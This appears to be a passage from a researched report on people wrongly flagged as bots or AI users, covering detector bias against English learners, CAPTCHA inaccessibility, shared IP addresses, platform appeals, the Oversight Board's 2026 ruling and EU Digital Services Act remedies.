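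In the largest re-test, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. About a quarter were by pupils whom schools class as English learners. After allowing for length, perplexity and the pupils' backgrounds, ten detectors flagged English learners more often and two flagged them less often. The effect was usually small, and learner status explained a meaningful share of the errors in only four detectors. The more accurate detectors were generally less biased, and Desklib, the best at telling AI essays from human ones, gave English learners and other pupils almost the same average scores.

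Desklib did worse in a test reported in *BAID* (2025) by Basu, Zhang and Raheja, who work for the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly. They report that it wrongly flagged 23% of learners' essays and 15% of other pupils', although the essays came partly from the same collection that Stowe and colleagues used. Basu and colleagues left each detector at its default threshold, while Stowe and colleagues had tuned the thresholds on similar essays. That may explain much of the difference between the two tests. If so, the size of the gap between learners and other pupils depends partly on a setting that a school or vendor chooses.

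| Essays | Detector | Learners or non-native writers wrongly flagged | Comparison group wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2023 | Average of seven | 61% | 5% |
| The same essays, Al Ali and colleagues | Plagramme | 23% | 0% |
| Czech essays, Al Ali and colleagues | Plagramme | 2% | 1% |
| US school essays, Basu and colleagues | Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| US school essays, Basu and colleagues | Radar | 37% | 35% |

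The gap has shrunk but persists in many current tools, and it is close to zero in some. None of these re-tests included Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram, the tools that matter most to students. Turnitin has checked its own detector and reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, about the length of many exam essays.

A gap this large changes how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose AI wrote ten of every 100 essays and the detector catches nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 23% of the honest essays, it produces about 21 false flags, and fewer than a third of all flags are correct. If it wrongly flags only 1%, it produces about one false flag, and nine in ten flags are correct. A teacher who treats flags at both error rates as equally strong evidence will accuse many honest learners.

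Seven of the detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested flagged non-white learners significantly more often than other pupils, and only one did so for white learners. The sample had 9,443 non-white learners and 1,221 white ones, so it could easily have missed a modest gap for the white group. Most detectors also flagged essays by Asian pupils more often and those by Black pupils less often. Yet in a 2023 survey cited in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino ones to say someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. A tenth of American teenagers overall said this. Teachers' suspicions, more than software, may cause the extra accusations. But the survey relied on the teenagers' own accounts, and their schools probably used different detectors from those Stowe and colleagues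 tested.

### Can editing or better software close the gap?

A learner who fears a false flag might pay a native speaker to polish the text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, examined 135,389 documents, mostly academic papers and application essays, before and after editing by the firm Wordvice, where Jeong works. The editors typically changed about a sixth of the text. For documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false-flag rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% and cut that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Applicants rarely know which detector a university uses, so they can rarely predict whether paid editing will raise or lower their risk. Using an AI editor is riskier still, and Karr and colleagues warn that this affects learners who rely on AI for translation.

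The 13 detectors in that test wrongly flagged from 0% to 100% of the unedited documents, partly because Park and colleagues applied the same cut-off to every detector. Some detectors were useless on this kind of writing, but the test included no essays by native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native speakers are flagged more often.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering cannot remove the problem. Let D be the total variation distance between a group's writing and AI writing, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. By definition, no detector that sees only the text can separate the two by more than D, so

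false positive rate ≥ detection rate − D

As a made-up example, suppose D is 0.75 for learners and 0.99 for other students. A detector that catches 90% of AI text must then wrongly flag at least 15% of what learners write, but the formula sets no minimum for the other students.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on D, which is very hard to measure for real students. D also tends to grow with the length of the text, because a longer essay gives more evidence of who wrote it. The argument is therefore strongest for short answers and weakest for dissertations. Four of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the unedited documents, but the test did not show that they also catch AI versions of the same documents.

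Researchers also disagree about what detectors measure. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that even detectors trained on labelled examples mostly measure how typical a text is, which would make the bias inherent. Al Ali and colleagues found only a weak correlation between detectors' scores and perplexity, one measure of typicality. If Al Ali and colleagues are right, a company could probably reduce the bias by training its detector on more writing by learners.

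### Autistic and disabled writers

Orion Newby, who won his case against Adelphi University, is autistic, and so is the English student whose university withdrew its finding of misconduct. Neither case shows that autism caused the flag. Chambers and Kelley collect similar stories, including that of a professor who was accused of writing emails with AI and blamed the accusation on being autistic. Diagnostic manuals describe autistic language with words that people also use about chatbots, such as "formal" and "repetitive".

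They then tested the idea on 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums about autism and the rest from 12 general forums with a similar style of post. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they kept only posts of more than 300 words and cut each to exactly 300, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds of a flag were 50% higher for the autism forums after allowing for other features of the text.

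The difference in flag rates between the autism forums and the general forums is statistically significant, but it amounts to four or five posts in a thousand and comes from one outdated detector. Chambers and Kelley had to infer who was autistic from the forum each person posted in. They think the true gap is larger, because the general forums must include autistic people too. Mixing the groups would shrink a real gap, but the forums also differ in subject, which could produce a gap even if autistic people are no more likely to be flagged. Posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others, so predictability, which is Liang's explanation for why non-native writers are flagged, doesn't seem to apply here.

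Basu and colleagues found no consistent pattern for disability in general. One detector wrongly flagged 81% of essays by disabled pupils and 63% of those by other pupils, another flagged 74% and 85% respectively, and the other two showed little difference.

### People who cannot pass the test

The challenges that sites set are a more certain barrier for blind and deaf people. Screen readers, which read the text on a page aloud to blind people, can't read a CAPTCHA made of distorted letters because it is a picture. If the site added a text description, bots could read it too. An audio version helps many blind people, but not those who are also deaf.

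Most CAPTCHAs block people who are blind, deaf or hard of hearing, or who have low vision or a cognitive disability such as dyslexia, according to W3C's *Introduction to "Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA"*. Information Matters' *Can CAPTCHA Be More Accessible* (2022) adds people who do not speak English. The W3C, which develops web standards, raised the problem in 2005 and published revised advice, *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), in December 2021. An earlier draft, *CAPTCHA update* (2018), says that for disabled people the test often "determines that the user is not human", and that many popular versions no longer keep bots out.

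Platforms do not report how many people fail for this reason. They may not be able to tell, since a blind user who gives up on a picture puzzle can leave the same record as a bot that failed it.

Voice checks could cause a similar problem. Someone who has lost their speech and talks through a speech-generating device produces synthetic audio, so even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would flag them. This is an inference from how such detectors work and doesn't show how many people are affected.

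### People who share an internet address

Many filters treat an internet address as if it belonged to one household or office. IPv4, the older type of address, allows only 4.3 billion of them, and the largest blocks went mainly to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago. Internet providers elsewhere, and mobile networks in particular, use a technique called carrier-grade NAT to put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. The customers do not choose this and usually do not know about it.

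In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed measured how shared addresses are treated at Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic for many websites. Their software identified shared addresses and got 98% of its test cases right. Cloudflare's own bot scores did not penalise these addresses. Cloudflare labelled 4.8% of requests from the median shared address as coming from bots, against 4.7% for other addresses, and the mean was lower for shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%. But Cloudflare's customers rate-limited shared addresses three times as often as other addresses, so their sites refused or slowed requests once too many had arrived from one address.

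People who share an internet address are probably flagged more often because limits count requests per address. In workshop slides, Giotsas (2025) reports that shared addresses send about 16 times as many requests as others. A limit of 100 requests a minute will stop a program copying a website, but it will also stop 150 people who share an address and each open one page a minute. A single abuser can also get everyone at the address blocked.

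This is the best measurement for any group here because it covers real traffic and compares how sites treated addresses with how suspicious the traffic was. But it counts addresses, not people, so the number of people affected could be much larger than the ratio suggests. The threefold figure is worldwide, but the burden probably falls mostly on poorer countries, because shared addresses are most common in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and African providers put the most users behind each one.

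Rate limiting is usually temporary and affects visitors whether or not they have accounts. Giotsas and Fayed did not study account suspensions. Facebook's account classifier also weighed an IP address's reputation, and nobody outside the company knows how well it allows for people sharing an address.

### Users of privacy browsers and VPNs

A VPN sends a person's traffic through another company's computers, so many customers share a few addresses, as with carrier-grade NAT. Most VPN users know they have one and can turn it off, but that is little help to people who use a VPN to get around censorship.

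People who use privacy browsers can be mistaken for bots for a different reason. A site can tell browsers apart by details such as the version and settings, and an anti-bot system can check whether those details look normal. Brave hides or alters some of them to make its users harder to track, and bot operators do the same to avoid detection.

This is the theory behind the complaints from Brave users on X in June 2026. Brendan Eich, Brave's chief executive, suggested that X's anti-bot systems were producing false positives, and mentioned at least one similar report from a Firefox user. Elon Musk replied "Looking into it" to one complaint. PiunikaWeb also found complaints from people who did not mention their browser, and cautioned that there was very little evidence that privacy browsers were to blame. Testing the theory would require comparing how often X flags similar accounts on different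 browsers, and only X has the data.

### People whose names look false

Facebook's requirement that people use the name they go by in everyday life has caused trouble for those whose names look invented or differ from their documents. Facebook flagged these people for using false names, not for automation. In September 2014 it locked drag performers and transgender people out of their accounts. Chris Cox, then its chief product officer, apologised the next month and explained that one person had reported several hundred of the accounts as fake. In 2015 Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota woman, wrote that Facebook had doubted her surname and locked her account, and other Native Americans described the same experience.

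A filter for odd names will wrongly flag the same families again and again, as happened with the Indiana lawyer Mark Zuckerberg. Transgender people face a further difficulty because their identity documents may show a name they no longer use. In December 2015 Facebook began testing a process that required people who reported a name to give more detail and let the account's owner explain any special circumstances. These cases became known because the people affected spoke up, so they don't show how often wrongful flags occur.

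### How wrong flags and failed appeals compound

The cause of a wrong flag can also make it harder to correct. Some of the Brave users who complained of being flagged also found that X's login, verification or appeal pages did not work. A blind person shut out by a CAPTCHA may face the same CAPTCHA on the appeal form. A student whose second-language essay looks like a chatbot's may have to defend it aloud in that language, and a panel can easily misunderstand the answers.

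Notices, forms and reviewers may also work less well in some languages. X's appeal figures by language cannot show whether they do, because spammers who never appeal distort them.

The effect can be worked out with invented numbers. Let f be the share of a group that a platform wrongly flags, a the share of those people who appeal, and s the share of appeals that succeed. Then

share left locked out = f × (1 − a × s)

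Members of Group A can easily read the platform's notices. Members of Group B are flagged at three times the rate, and they are less likely to appeal and less likely to win.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 (0.3%) |
| Appeal | 600 (60%) | 1,200 (40%) |
| Win | 300 (50%) | 300 (25%) |
| Still locked out | 700 | 2,700 |

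Group B's members are three times as likely to be flagged and almost four times as likely to stay locked out. Their lower chance of winning an appeal adds little to the gap here because appeals help few people in either group. Suppose the platform improved its process so that 90% of wrongly flagged people in Group A and 50% in Group B got their accounts back. Then 100 people in Group A and 1,500 in Group B would remain locked out. Both groups would be better off than before, but Group B would have 15 times as many people locked out as Group A.

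The platform would have trouble noticing any of this. In the table, it restores 300 accounts in each group, so it would appear to treat the groups equally if it only counted corrected mistakes. A manager could also assume that Group B's flags are more accurate because fewer of them are reversed on appeal. If the platform trains its classifier on reviewers' decisions, as Facebook did, Group B's 900 rejected appeals would be wrongly labeled as abuse in the training data, compared with 300 from Group A. This could raise Group B's flag rate further.

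## What happens when a flagged person appeals to the platform?

Suspended users appeal first to the company that suspended them, and most go no further. Companies publish little about how they handle these appeals. Outsiders know about the process mainly from users' accounts, one ruling by the Oversight Board (a body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions), and counts that large platforms must publish in the EU.

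### The appeal as users meet it

The notice is the user's only guide to what they have to disprove. Camille Hanson, the English teacher in Portugal, knew that Meta suspected fraud but not which post had raised the suspicion. Some people are told even less. In a public comment in the Oversight Board's *How best to ensure due process and fairness* (2026), a group administrator describes losing Facebook and Instagram accounts "without meaningful notice, explanation, or access to a functional appeal process". The administrator hired a lawyer, which most users could not afford to do. The lawyer sent Meta a formal demand letter, and the administrator was still waiting for an answer.

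The European Commission's preliminary view is that appeals on Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users explain themselves or add evidence, EUbusiness reports. This is a particular problem for people flagged as bots, who may have to explain a pattern of behaviour rather than defend a post. Lena, the invented bicycle repairer, would have nowhere to write that she shares a tablet with two club volunteers, which might be what a reviewer needs to know.

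Objecting to a platform's decision doesn't always start an appeal. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), the company has since 2022 counted an objection as an appeal only if the content is sent for another review, which doesn't happen in "many cases of spam". That rule covers posts, not accounts, but behaviour that looks automated is often labelled spam.

Users in the EU have six months to appeal, which helps people like Lena who rarely log in. How many times a person can appeal is less clear. When Meta rejected Hanson's appeal, it told her she could not ask for another review, while X has let at least one person appeal 23 times.

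Answers seem to come either very quickly or very late. X rejected some appeals within seconds in March 2026, and many Meta users have described similar refusals. Talon Doak, the Calgary DJ, had heard nothing after 130 days. A refusal within seconds almost certainly comes from software. It may still be correct, but software that reviews the same evidence again will normally reach the same conclusion.

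Some people try to reach a human by paying for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes round-the-clock access to support agents by email or chat. Banned users have no account to subscribe with, so some opened a new one. They told the Oversight Board that they still got no meaningful help, and some lost the new account too, because Meta forbids people to open another account after a ban.

Meta's free alternative is an AI support assistant, which it began testing in December 2025 and rolled out widely in March 2026. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, the assistant replies in under five seconds, shows users why their content was removed and how they can appeal, and gets mostly positive feedback. But it works mostly inside the apps. At the March launch, it helped people who could not log in only in "select cases" in the United States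 and Canada. Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who lost her accounts six months later, could reach only chatbots, which did not solve her problem.

Charles Fossett-Lee, the owner of the children's gym in Santa Barbara, appealed without success after Meta linked his accounts to predatory behaviour. Woodrow (2025), in *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, reports that Meta restored the accounts and admitted its error only after her television station intervened. More than 500 people have complained to the BBC about Facebook and Instagram bans that they could not appeal, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site.

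### The Oversight Board's ruling of June 2026

Meta's Oversight Board has taken cases since 2020, mostly about individual posts. It reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021 but did not rule on a permanent ban until 2026. The Board's charter does not let it hear appeals from banned users, although Arab News' *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans* (2026) describes it as a last resort for them. It could rule on a ban that June only because Meta had referred the case as a pilot.

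In a case unrelated to bots, Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers in 2025 because its owner had threatened a journalist, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Two of his posts showed her face with a bullseye over it. She complained to Meta employees she happened to know. Meta removed a sexual insult after her first complaint, but found the threats and closed the account only after her second.

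On 4 June 2026 the Board ruled that the ban was correct. It also made five criticisms of the way Meta handles accounts.

The Board said that Meta had left the journalist in danger, and that someone without her contacts would have had no recourse. It added that the delay was also unfair to the account's owner, because earlier action would have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

Meta's rules were also hard to follow. Meta can ban an account that collects too many strikes, or ban it immediately for a single "egregious" violation. Only some violations lead to a strike, and strikes expire after a year. Meta explains these rules across several pages, two of which conflict. According to one, a 30-day restriction may follow five strikes, and according to the other, ten. Someone Meta mistakes for a fake account is in much the same position as someone banned for a single violation, because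 they get no series of warnings to alert them to the problem.

The Board also criticized Meta for giving reviewers no clear framework for judging what counts as egregious, so two reviewers might treat the same account differently. Its other criticism was that Meta had no penalty between strikes and a permanent ban for such violations. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It had restricted this owner ten times, but each time it only stopped him from broadcasting live, a feature that accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers don't have.

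The ruling mattered to other banned users mainly because of the public comments. The Board received more than 750 that met its terms, largely from people who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others had lost their accounts after strangers took them over. Many could not appeal, never received an explanation or could not download their data, and many believed that no person had reviewed their case, even on appeal.

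People with a grievance are the most likely to write in, so the comments are not a representative sample of banned users. The Oversight Board did not check each story, and some of the writers must have broken the rules. One comment on the Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) is from a woman who had an Instagram account for more than 15 years and lost it after copyright complaints that may or may not have been justified. The Board calls the reports of instant refusals anecdotal, but they match what its members had been hearing for years. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell, a Board member, describes "a constant drumbeat" of users desperate to find a human being. He also accepts that many bans are entirely legitimate.

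The Board ended with five principles, which it addressed to all social media companies:

1. Give users clear and complete rules on permanent bans, including the point at which strikes lead to one.
2. Give banned users detailed reasons, including the role of automation and of any government request, and keep those reasons and the appeal available after the ban.
3. Share information with other companies about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
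4. Provide effective and fair appeals, in which users can write out their reasons, and give priority to human review in edge cases.
5. Publish detailed figures on banned accounts, including the rule behind each ban, by region and language.

The fourth principle addresses the main problem in most complaints. The Board wrote that appeals don't work if a company runs the decision through the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". A written explanation from the user changes the inputs. Lena could mention the tablet, but she would first have to guess that it mattered, so she would need the second principle as well.

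Under the fifth principle, the Board asked for the number of bans and the rules behind them, but not for the number that users appeal or that the company reverses, which would reveal more about mistakes. Meta's report on hateful conduct has a heading for these figures, "Correcting mistakes", but its report on fake accounts does not.

### Meta's response

Before the ruling, Meta promised in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) to implement whatever the Board decided. The Board upheld the ban, so Meta did not have to change anything. Meta also says it publicly responds to every Board recommendation, but the Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot.

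Meta welcomed the decision and said it would publish initial responses after a review, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Meta does not seem to have given a fuller reply since. In June, Engadget wrote in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that it was unclear whether Meta would make any substantial changes.

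Even formal recommendations may achieve less than they appear to. By the end of 2025, Meta had answered 326 of them and committed to implementing 80%, or to "exploring the feasibility" of doing so. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta says it has completed an old recommendation to publish how many accounts it restricts and why. The Board was still asking for much the same thing in June 2026.

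The Board returned to the subject on 20 October, after Meta wrongly acted against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and used its fraud rules against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Neither was a reported case of bot detection. The Oversight Board (2026) reasonably asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a Meta programme that ensures a person reviews decisions about listed accounts before they take effect. However, the programme doesn't help people who aren't on the list, and hardly anybody wrongly taken for a bot is on it.

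The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, announces another case about a permanent ban. Meta disabled an Instagram account after a human reviewer found that its profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. The account's name also contained a racial slur. This time the Board could make formal recommendations, but Meta again chose the case, and the owner never appealed. So neither of the Board's two cases on permanent bans came from a user who says that Meta made a mistake, and neither tests how an appeal works.

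### How often platforms change their minds

Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal appeals in the two years to February 2026, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The total covers posts, adverts and listings as well as accounts.

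Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025, the first to use a common EU template. Platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 39.1% of them. The rates varied enormously:

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
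| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The shops probably reverse so many decisions because a seller can correct a listing or supply a missing document. Users of most social platforms can't do anything comparable and have to persuade the company that it was wrong.

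Part of the gap between 30% and 39.1% may come from what each total includes. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes, so Maynard left it out. Counting all of them as unsuccessful would cut Maynard's rate to 28%. The companies report their own figures and define a complaint in different ways. Platforms published newer reports in August 2026.

Reversal rates for account suspensions look lower. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored about one account for every five EU complaints about "Account Integrity" terminations. X's reversal rates for automated spam suspensions of English- and Spanish-language accounts were even lower the year before. These are the closest figures to a reversal rate for people flagged as bots, but most of the accounts may well have deserved suspension.

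### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 39.1% rate covers only the decisions that users contested, and people who know they did nothing wrong are more likely to contest one, so it is not a measure of how often platforms get decisions wrong overall.

Suppose a platform suspends 1 million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to people who did nothing wrong. A fifth of those people appeal, but only 1% of the rest do. The platform receives 20,000 justified appeals and 9,000 unjustified ones. If it decides every one correctly, it reverses 20,000 of 29,000, or 69%, although only 10% of its suspensions were wrong. In general, if w is the share of suspensions that are wrong, a the share of wrongly suspended people who appeal and b the share of everybody else who appeals, then perfect review gives

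reversal rate = (w × a) ÷ (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

The result depends heavily on b, the share of rightly suspended users who appeal. In the table, three invented platforms each suspend 1 million accounts, 100,000 of them wrongly, and a fifth of the wrongly suspended users appeal.

| | Rightly suspended users who appeal | Justified appeals granted | Reversal rate | Wrongly suspended people still locked out |
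|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 1% | All | 69% | 80,000 |
| Platform B | 10% | All | 18% | 80,000 |
| Platform C | 1% | A quarter | 17% | 95,000 |

Platforms B and C report almost the same reversal rate. Platform B decides every appeal correctly but receives many that should fail, while platform C rejects three out of four honest people who appeal. A regulator could not tell the two apart from their published figures. Platform A also decides every appeal correctly, but 80,000 people remain locked out because they never appealed.

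Dividing reversals by all suspensions doesn't solve the problem either. It gives 2% for platforms A and B and 0.5% for platform C, so the platform with the worst review appears to make the fewest mistakes.

Meta's estimate that about nine in ten of its content removals are correct can be true even if social platforms reverse a third or more of contested decisions, because the estimate covers removals in general and not just contested ones. This makes it a better guide to errors for outsiders than the reversal rate, but it covers only posts.

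### The platforms' side

Spammers and fraudsters appeal too, because appealing is free and a restored account with a long history and real followers is worth more to them than a new one. Passing a challenge doesn't prove that a user is honest, as Facebook's checks in 2018 showed.

A detailed notice would also help people who run accounts in bulk. If Google had told Noah Dunnagan that a dormant login and a gifted trial had triggered his suspension, it would also have shown them which combination to avoid. This argument is weaker for the Board's other requests, because a fraudster learns very little from a box for writing an explanation.

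Attackers also target support channels, and in May 2026 some abused Meta's support chatbot against about 34,000 accounts. Thieves can exploit any channel that returns accounts to locked-out owners, so some of the checks that frustrate honest users protect other people's accounts.

The clearest evidence of abuse comes from YouTube. Maynard counts 1,654,304 suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" across the very large platforms in the second half of 2025, and YouTube imposed 1,516,915 of them. Under EU law, a platform that imposes such a suspension first warns the person, then stops processing their complaints for a time. Platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports about other people's content.

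YouTube decided just 7 million complaints in the same period, so these people may account for much of its low reversal rate. If each of the 1.5 million had filed three complaints and lost them all, they would account for about 4.6 million of the 6.3 million that YouTube rejected. Without those complaints, its reversal rate would have been around 27%, close to the 30% or more on other large social platforms. Three complaints per person is a guess, and YouTube may not have decided all of them, but the calculation shows how much a minority of persistent complainants can lower a reversal rate.

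Another possible explanation for YouTube's figures is that it rejects honest people's appeals too readily and then penalises them for trying again. Suspended X users advise each other to keep appealing, and some say they succeeded on about the fifth attempt. A platform that wrongly rejected the first four appeals would have recorded four unfounded complaints from the same person. The EU rule applies only to plainly baseless complaints, but the platform decides which complaints are baseless.

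## Which legal rights does a wrongly flagged person have?

A flagged person's rights depend mostly on where they live. A single EU law entitles them to the reasons for the decision, a free appeal and an outside review, while an American suspended by the same platform has little beyond the terms of service. Neither place has a law specifically about bot flags, so people who contest a flag have to use rules written for deleted posts, personal data, contracts or monopolies, some of which are poorly suited to the problem.

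### The Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to online services with users in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 17 covers every hosting service, meaning any that stores what its users upload. A host that suspends or closes an account must send the owner a "clear and specific" statement of reasons by the day the restriction starts. The statement must include the facts, the rule and how the user broke it, whether software detected the problem or made the decision, and the ways to object.

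Article 20 also requires online platforms, which are hosts that spread their users' posts to the public, to offer an appeal, but it exempts small companies. Users have at least six months to appeal, free of charge, and the platform must correct a wrong decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise appeal decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The refusals that some X users received within seconds in March 2026 appear to conflict with that rule. But Article 20 doesn't plainly require a person to read each appeal, and a company could argue that an employee need only supervise the software and check a sample.

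Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must take part in good faith and pays the body's fees if the user wins, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. The user can still go to court at any stage.

Articles 17 and 20 suit deleted posts better than bot flags. They apply when a platform acts because the user's "information" is illegal or breaks its terms, but a bot flag may be based on logins, devices and timing instead. The wording therefore allows a platform to argue that such a suspension falls outside both articles, though that would be a strange result because both expressly list account suspensions.

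Article 17 also applies only if the host has the user's contact details, so a website doesn't have to give reasons to a visitor it blocks because of a shared internet address. The Act's preamble excludes email and private messaging from the definition of an online platform. A European in Noah Dunnagan's position could therefore use Article 20 for a YouTube channel but probably not for Gmail.

### How a wrong flag can cost someone their reasons

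Under Article 17(2), a host does not have to give reasons when the information is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Recital 55, a paragraph of the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles, ties this exception to intentional manipulation of the service, in particular through bots and fake accounts. The exception makes sense for real spam, because a company that closes a million spam accounts shouldn't have to explain each closure.

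The exception to the right to reasons depends on what the content is, not on what the platform believes it to be, so a real person who posted honestly keeps that right after a wrong flag. But the platform applies the exception first, relying on the same classifier that made the mistake.

Suppose Lena, the fictional bicycle repairer, had used her scheduling tool to advertise her shop in the six groups, and the platform mistook her for a spam bot. Her advertisement was honest and six posts are hardly high volume, so the platform would owe her reasons, but it would think it didn't. It could close her account without telling her which rule she had supposedly broken, whether it had used automation, or how she could object. She would then have to argue that the exception didn't apply before she knew what she was accused of.

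The exception shouldn't affect people who sell nothing. An account like Justin Diego's, which never posted, contains no commercial content. Article 20 has no matching exception, so Lena could still appeal, and her six months to do so would start only when the platform informed her of the decision.

In the reported cases, vague reasons are more common than none. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, describes losing the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment-lending project in May because Meta had closed the Facebook account linked to them. Meta's email gave no specific reason, and nobody outside Meta knows how it labelled the case. When he followed the link to object, he read that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't sent any. Meta told the news site that it provides reasons as the Act requires,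 but did not answer when asked whether a person always oversees appeals.

### What the Commission has done about it

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it announced that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because appeals had no room for explanations or evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

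On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta will add a text box to its appeal form and let users attach up to three files. From about the end of March 2027, Europeans wrongly flagged as bots should be able to explain their circumstances in an appeal, for example that they share a tablet with other people.

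It is less clear whether anyone will read the new evidence. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship and has recorded more than 700 reports across Europe this year. She wants Meta to explain who checks it and how much of the checking software does, and she wants the Commission to push for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) includes her comments and the Commission's reply to the news site. The Commission said that closing the case does not mean it has found that Meta complies. It has no other open proceedings on Meta's appeals, though it could start new ones.

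Three days after accepting Meta's promises, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements. One of its complaints is that Meta failed to detect fake accounts that post these ads in bulk, often automatically. If the Commission confirms the findings, Meta could have to pay up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company can both catch more scammers and run a better appeal process. But Meta has just escaped a fine over appeals and now faces one over missed fakes, so it probably has more reason to tighten its filters than to loosen them.

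People can also complain to national regulators. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about platforms restricting accounts or services without proper reasons, and opened 26 proceedings, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) in *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень*. Such proceedings can make a platform change its practices, but they aren't a way for someone to recover their own account.

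### What the independent bodies achieve

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the bodies that regulators have certified under Article 21. According to its *Transparency Report*, it covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, is free for users, and took an average of 65 days to decide a case in the year to March 2026. Suspensions quickly became its most common type of dispute after it began accepting them in June 2025.

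By March 2026, users had sent the appeals body more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, more than 5,000 of which were within its scope. It decided fewer than 150 on the evidence and overturned the platform's decision in 35% of them. Nearly all its other decisions were default decisions, which it may issue in the user's favour when the platform has not supplied the relevant material within 30 days. Meta sent the material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

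Counting these defaults as wins greatly inflates the success rate. The centre doesn't publish a separate number of defaults for suspensions, but it reports 7,378 defaults in total. Roughly 2,300 of those were in disputes about individual posts, which leaves about 5,000 for suspensions.

| Decisions to March 2026 | Number | For the user |
|---|---|---|
| All disputes, with defaults | 10,285 | 88% |
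| All disputes, on the evidence | 2,907 | 59% |
| Suspensions, with defaults | About 5,200 | About 98% |
| Suspensions, on the evidence | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Users formally won about 98% of suspension disputes, although the centre agreed with the platform in most of the cases it could examine. The 35% isn't a reliable error rate either, because the platforms determined which cases the centre saw. If they sent the ones with the clearest violations, the true share of wrong suspensions would be higher, but they may equally have sent whichever cases were easiest to find.

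A default decision often changes nothing for the user. The centre's rulings don't bind the platform, and platforms don't consistently report whether they have followed them. In one known success, TikTok had suspended a Romanian under its hate speech rules. TikTok sent the centre the post, the centre found nothing hateful in it, and TikTok said it had carried out the decision. Users with default decisions write to the centre every week to complain that the process fell short of their expectations.

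The centre's procedure also works less well for bot flags than for other labels. The centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules and checks it against the platform's own policies. Someone flagged over logins or shared devices may have no such post, and a reviewer can't tell from an ordinary photograph whether a program uploaded it. Meta and the others have sometimes sent the profile's biography instead, which the centre calls "of little use".

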